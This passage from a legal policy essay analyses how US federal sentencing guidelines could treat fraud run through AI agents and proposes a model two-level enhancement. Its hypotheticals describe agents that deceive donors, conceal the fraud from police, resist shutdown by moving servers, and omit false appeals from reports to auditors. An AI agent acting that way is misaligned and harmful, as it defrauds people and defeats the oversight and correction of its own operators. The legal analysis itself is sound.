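This view of culpability at sentencing is too narrow, because two people can have the same intent to defraud while only one works hard to make the money untraceable. But NACDL is right that unusual conduct is not wrong in itself. For example, having agents write appeals in rhyming verse is unusual, but it does no additional harm to the donors.

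NACDL also objects that nobody has established how people typically commit each kind of fraud, so judges would have no baseline for comparing a defendant's conduct. It doubts that judges are the right people to decide which technology is emerging, and notes that the average federal judge was almost 68 in 2024, while the median defendant sentenced to prison in 2021 was 35. Judges often rule on subjects they didn't grow up with, but they may need expert witnesses to do it, which is a lot to require for a two-level increase.

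NACDL would prefer a jury to decide whether an offence was sophisticated. This is a weak objection to the guidelines, because they are advisory and the Supreme Court lets judges find the facts used to apply them. It would be a much stronger objection to a statute that raised the maximum sentence when the offender used AI, because a jury must normally find any fact that raises the maximum.

The existing two-level increase for sophisticated means also has a minimum. If the offence level is still below 12 after the increase, the judge raises it to 12. NACDL gives the example of a first offender at level 6, whose range would rise from 0–6 months to 10–16 months. The delegator in version A would only move from level 23 to level 25. A minimum like this has its largest effect on the smallest frauds, so it is a poor response to worries about scale.

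In *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise and limited government, supports most of the definition. It agrees that a fraud is worse if the offender's methods increased its scale or made it especially hard to detect. It objects only to the phrase about technology, which it suspects is really about AI. If so, it says, the Commission should name AI and explain why AI makes a difference. The foundation would rather have a rule that eventually becomes obsolete than one so vague that it might lengthen a fraudster's sentence for driving a newly fuel-efficient car.

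### The February hearing

At the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Hearing on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), both the Justice Department and the Federal Defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, opposed the phrase "advanced or emerging technologies". They agreed on this although Amanda Riedel, for the Justice Department, wanted a general increase for sophisticated means and Michael Caruso, for the Federal Defenders, wanted to abolish the existing one.

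Riedel asked whether an "emerging" technology had to be new to the victim, the offender or the judge, and said her 79-year-old father considers YouTube TV emerging. She pointed out that anyone who runs a Google search is using AI, and warned that some judges might apply the increase to everyone who used WhatsApp. The Department's position had changed considerably since its 2024 letter, under which any use of AI would have triggered the increase.

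Vice Chair Claire Murray then asked them to set the drafting problems aside and say whether sophistication makes a crime worse. Caruso agreed that, in fraud cases, someone who devises a highly skilled or hard-to-detect scheme is more responsible than someone who doesn't. Riedel said that hidden crimes last longer, hurt more people and tie up scarce investigators. The Defenders' own definition would require great skill or complexity that made the offence unusually difficult to detect, investigate or prosecute.

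The Probation Officers Advisory Group was more favourable to naming technology. Its chair, Joshua Luria, supported an increase based on advanced or emerging technologies and gave AI as an example, but acknowledged that it is hard to tell when a technology stops emerging. He also wanted the Commission to say whether judges should decide if a technology is emerging as of the offence or as of sentencing, which could be years later. Under questioning, Luria suggested concentrating on what offenders are trying to achieve, such as hiding their identity or their property, which can be done without new technology, as with a secret compartment for drugs.

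Abraham Rein, speaking for a group of defence practitioners, said that courts had treated using a post office box or an alias as sophisticated means. His group would replace the concept with a list of specific acts, such as hiding money in shell companies. Jami Johnson, speaking for the Tribal Issues Advisory Group, worried that examples would stay in use after they were outdated. She had found that courts kept citing an old method of calculating fraud losses for years after the Commission had expressly abolished it. If early cases treat the use of an AI agent as sophisticated, lawyers may still cite them after agents have become common in offices.

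According to figures from the hearing, courts apply the existing increase in about 14% of economic crime cases. But Caruso said that ten federal districts apply it in more than 20% of cases and 15 in less than 5%, including five that never apply it. Riedel replied that large districts prosecute more complicated frauds. Either that or inconsistent application could plausibly explain the variation, and the figures don't show which does.

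Caruso's evidence of double counting was stronger. Courts gave the increase in nearly 20% of cases where the loss added 14 levels, as a $600,000 loss did at the time, and in nearly 49% of cases where it added 24. About half of the offenders in that second group did not receive the increase, so Caruso overstated the pattern when he called it close to automatic for the largest frauds. Larger frauds may also be more complex, but judges could be treating the size of a fraud as proof of its sophistication. They could easily make the same mistake about AI agents, because a large number of victims is often the most visible sign of an agent's work.

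### What the Commission adopted

On 16 April 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) announced a package of amendments without mentioning sophisticated means. Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, lists the subjects of all seven amendments, and sophisticated means isn't among them. Bishop (2026), in *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*, includes it among the proposals the Commission declined to adopt. Bishop says the proposal would have eliminated the sophisticated-means increase, but it would have moved or redefined the increase.

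The old definition, "especially complex or especially intricate" conduct, therefore still applies. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) lists neither AI nor sophisticated means as a priority, but it includes a planned general evaluation of the guidelines, so the Commission could revisit the subject.

### Six levels for a drone

The Commission acted much faster on drones because Congress ordered it, in a law of December 2025, to raise the sentencing range for all offences involving the use of a drone, and set the minimum increases. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment to the Sentencing Guidelines (Preliminary)* (2026) adds exactly those minimums, which are six levels if the offender is convicted of an offence to which the new law's own penalty for knowingly operating a drone in connection with a felony applies, and four levels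 if the offence otherwise involved the use of a drone. Possessing a drone is not enough. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) approved the rule on 27 August, and it takes effect on 15 March 2027 unless Congress intervenes.

The rule requires no proof that the drone made the crime worse. If the delegator in version A flew a drone over a real hospital to get footage for the appeals, a four-level increase would raise the sentencing range from 46–57 months to 70–87, and a six-level increase would raise it to 87–108. Using AI agents to write and send all 40,000 appeals adds no levels by itself, even though the agents did far more than the drone to deceive the donors.

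The drone rule has a useful provision on double counting. If the use of the drone is also the only conduct behind another increase, the judge applies whichever gives the higher offence level. If a court considered the hospital footage sophisticated and had no other reason to find sophisticated means, the delegator would get only the drone increase. But because of the word "only", an offender who hides in two slightly different ways could receive two increases for what is really the same wrong.

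### A trigger that fits nearly everyone

In 1995, Congress told the Commission to lengthen sentences for people who used computers to distribute child abuse images. Its reasons resembled those for punishing the use of AI today. Computers could give the images an almost limitless audience and made offenders harder to investigate. The resulting guideline adds two levels for using a computer.

This rule distinguished between offenders when many still used the post. By the 2019 fiscal year, more than 95% of people sentenced for offences such as possessing or distributing these images received the increase, according to a 2021 Commission report, so the two levels had in effect become part of the starting score. Using a computer also no longer indicates much about the size of the audience. Someone who sends one image to one person gets the same increase as someone who runs a large website.

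The Commission could not easily correct this on its own because the rule came from Congress. In 2012, the Commission asked Congress for express authority to change the parts of this guideline that were based on congressional instructions. The drone rule could create the same problem if drones become as ordinary as vans.

A sentencing increase tied to a technology can also fail because courts never apply it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) delete an increase for trespassers who invaded certain protected computers and caused losses above $2,500. Courts had not applied it in the previous five fiscal years. An increase for AI agents seems more likely to fail for the same reason as the increase for using a computer.

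### Does the extra time deter anyone?

Studies of sentence increases can separate deterrence from the effect of locking people up. Suppose a robber would have received five years and now receives ten. The robber is in prison for the first five years either way, so the increase doesn't put more robbers behind bars during that time. If robberies fall soon after the change, deterrence is a more likely explanation, as long as nothing else changed.

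Daniel Kessler and Steven Levitt used this reasoning in a 1999 study of California's Proposition 8, which from 1982 lengthened sentences for people who committed certain serious crimes after earlier serious convictions. They compared the crimes the law covered, such as robbery and burglary of homes, with crimes it didn't cover, and with crime in the rest of the country. They estimated that the law reduced the covered crimes by 4% in the first year and 8% after three years.

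Cheryl Webster, Anthony Doob and Franklin Zimring challenged this result in 2006. Kessler and Levitt had used figures for every second year. When the critics added the missing years, they found that crime had begun to fall before Proposition 8 passed, and that the fall did not speed up afterwards. They also questioned whether the other crimes were a fair comparison. Levitt rejected the criticism, but a result that depends so heavily on how one interprets the trend before the law is a weak basis for predicting the effect of another law.

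In a 2012 article, David Abrams studied add-on penalties for using a gun in a crime, which are closer to the increase Monaco had in mind. American states introduced these penalties at different times, so Abrams could compare changes in states that had just passed such a law with changes in states that hadn't. He estimated that the average law reduced gun robberies by about 5% within three years. His design is more convincing than the California study's because it doesn't depend on a single state.

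Even so, 5% is a small effect for penalties that often add years to a sentence and that most robbers can understand. A two-level increase for using an AI agent would add only 11 months to the bottom of the range in version A. At the hearing, Rein doubted that higher penalties would push criminals towards methods that are easier to detect, though he admitted he had no data. The Justice Department seems to recognise that few offenders know the penalties. When it asked for longer fentanyl sentences in its 2024 letter, it also asked the Commission to issue a public service announcement about them. An increase for AI agents therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on deterrence.

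It would also be hard to tell whether the increase had any effect. A federal rule that covered every offence from the same day would leave researchers no unaffected offences or states for comparison. If the rule covered only fraud at first, they could compare trends in fraud with trends in other crimes that people commit through agents. The Commission would also need a baseline. Its staff already code the reports that probation officers prepare for sentencing, so they could start recording the use of AI agents before any rule exists. These records would show how often convicted offenders use agents and what they use them for, but would miss offenders who are never caught.

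### Six choices

The trigger for the enhancement should describe what a program can do, because "artificial intelligence" also covers spell-checkers and search engines, and "emerging technology" has no stable meaning. An AI agent is distinctive because it can keep committing an offence, and change its methods, without anyone approving each step. Some older programs also act without supervision, such as Robert Morris's worm, which spread across the internet while Morris could do little to stop it. Excluding a program like that because it followed fixed rules would be arbitrary. The trigger can safely cover all programs that act without supervision if the rest of the clause is narrow.

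The second choice is what the offender must have known. The probation officers opposed a knowledge requirement because it would complicate the rule. Carl Reddix, speaking for a group that advises the Commission on the impact of sentences, wanted proof that the defendant had personally used, directed or knowingly exploited the sophisticated methods. Reddix's position suits AI agents better, because it spares people who didn't know their agents had hidden something.

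The drafter must then decide what the program must have done for the enhancement to apply. Italy's test of whether the consequences were worse would suit an American rule poorly, because the loss table already accounts for financial harm. The fraud guideline also adds two levels for a conscious or reckless risk of death or serious injury, which would cover agents that endangered patients by breaking into a hospital's computers. Existing rules may still miss the use of a program to avoid discovery and the act of making a program hard for other people to stop, especially when the method is simple. Using a program for the purpose of avoiding discovery should be enough, even if the attempt fails.

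A two-level increase would match the one for sophisticated means, so lawyers would have little reason to argue over which one applies. The four- and six-level increases for drones are a bad precedent because Congress set them as minimums for any use of a drone, however little it contributed to the crime. The new increase should not carry a minimum offence level. Without one, the first offender in NACDL's example would move from level 6 to level 8, where the range is still 0 to 6 months.

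The overlap rule should be stricter than the one for drones. It should block a second increase for the same harm, even if the offender caused it in two ways. It should also stop judges from using the number of victims as evidence that the clause applies.

Finally, the rule needs an expiry date. Five years would give the Commission time to collect cases, and it could then check for the warning signs seen in older rules: courts never apply the increase, apply it to nearly everyone, or apply it differently depending on the district. If the Commission renewed the clause in a new form, it could tell courts which earlier decisions to stop following.

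### A clause for AI agents

A clause based on these choices could go into the fraud guideline first:

> **Hiding or protecting an autonomous program**
>
> 1. Add two levels if the defendant committed the offence through an AI agent, or another program that acts without a person's approval of each step, and intentionally:
>    - (a) used the program to hide the offence or the defendant's identity, beyond any deception needed to commit the offence; or
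>    - (b) made it substantially harder for other people to stop the program.
> 2. Paragraph 1 also applies if the defendant learned that the program was doing either of these things, could have ended it, and chose not to.
> 3. Apply this increase only once. Do not apply it because of the number of victims, the amount lost, or conduct that the prosecution needed to prove the offence. If another increase punishes the same conduct or harm, apply only the larger.
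> 4. This rule expires after five years unless the Commission renews it. Before renewing it, the Commission must publish how often, where and for what conduct courts have applied it.

The table compares the clause with the two American proposals. The Justice Department did not draft any text, so its column is based on the description in its letter.

| Case | Justice Department, 2024 | Commission's definition, 2025 | Model clause |
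|---|---|---|---|
| A swindler uses AI to correct the spelling in one letter | Increase | Probably none | None |
| Version A, as first described | Increase | Unclear | None |
| Version A, and the agents change the charity's name after every 20 donors so that police can't connect the complaints | Increase | Probably an increase | Two levels |
| Version A, and the agents must move to new servers if anyone tries to shut them down | Increase | Probably an increase | Two levels |
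| Version B, if the delegator is guilty of a lesser offence | Increase | Unclear | None |
| Version C | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

In version A as first described, the sentencing range doesn't change. The fake charity's name doesn't trigger the clause, because the fraud could not work without it. Changing the name to confuse the police would trigger the clause and raise the offence level from 23 to 25. If the delegator also moved the money through twenty accounts and received two levels for sophisticated means, the total would stay at 25, because both increases punish the same attempt to avoid being traced.

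The clause adds nothing to the sentence in the basic version A, where one person ran a fraud that would otherwise have needed a gang. Some prosecutors would object to this, but any increase for running a large operation alone belongs with the guidelines' increase for organisers. If the clause covered everyone whose agents did the work of five people, it would soon apply to almost everyone who delegates to agents, and become as routine as the increase for using a computer.

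In version B, the delegator ignored the warnings but didn't hide anything or stop anyone from intervening, so the clause adds nothing. If the delegator had discovered that the agents were leaving false appeals out of their reports to the charity's auditors and let them carry on, the clause would add two levels, unless the prosecution needed that discovery to prove recklessness. In version C, the delegator isn't guilty, so there is no sentence to increase. Even if a legislature made the delegator guilty without fault, the clause would not apply, because the delegator neither ordered any concealment nor knew of it.

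The hardest cases will involve vague instructions. A delegator who tells the agents to "be discreet" may want them to protect donors' private information or to keep the police away. The judge would have to look at the rest of the instructions, what the agents reported back, and whether the delegator objected. If that evidence fits both readings equally well, the prosecution has not proved intent and the judge should not add the two levels.
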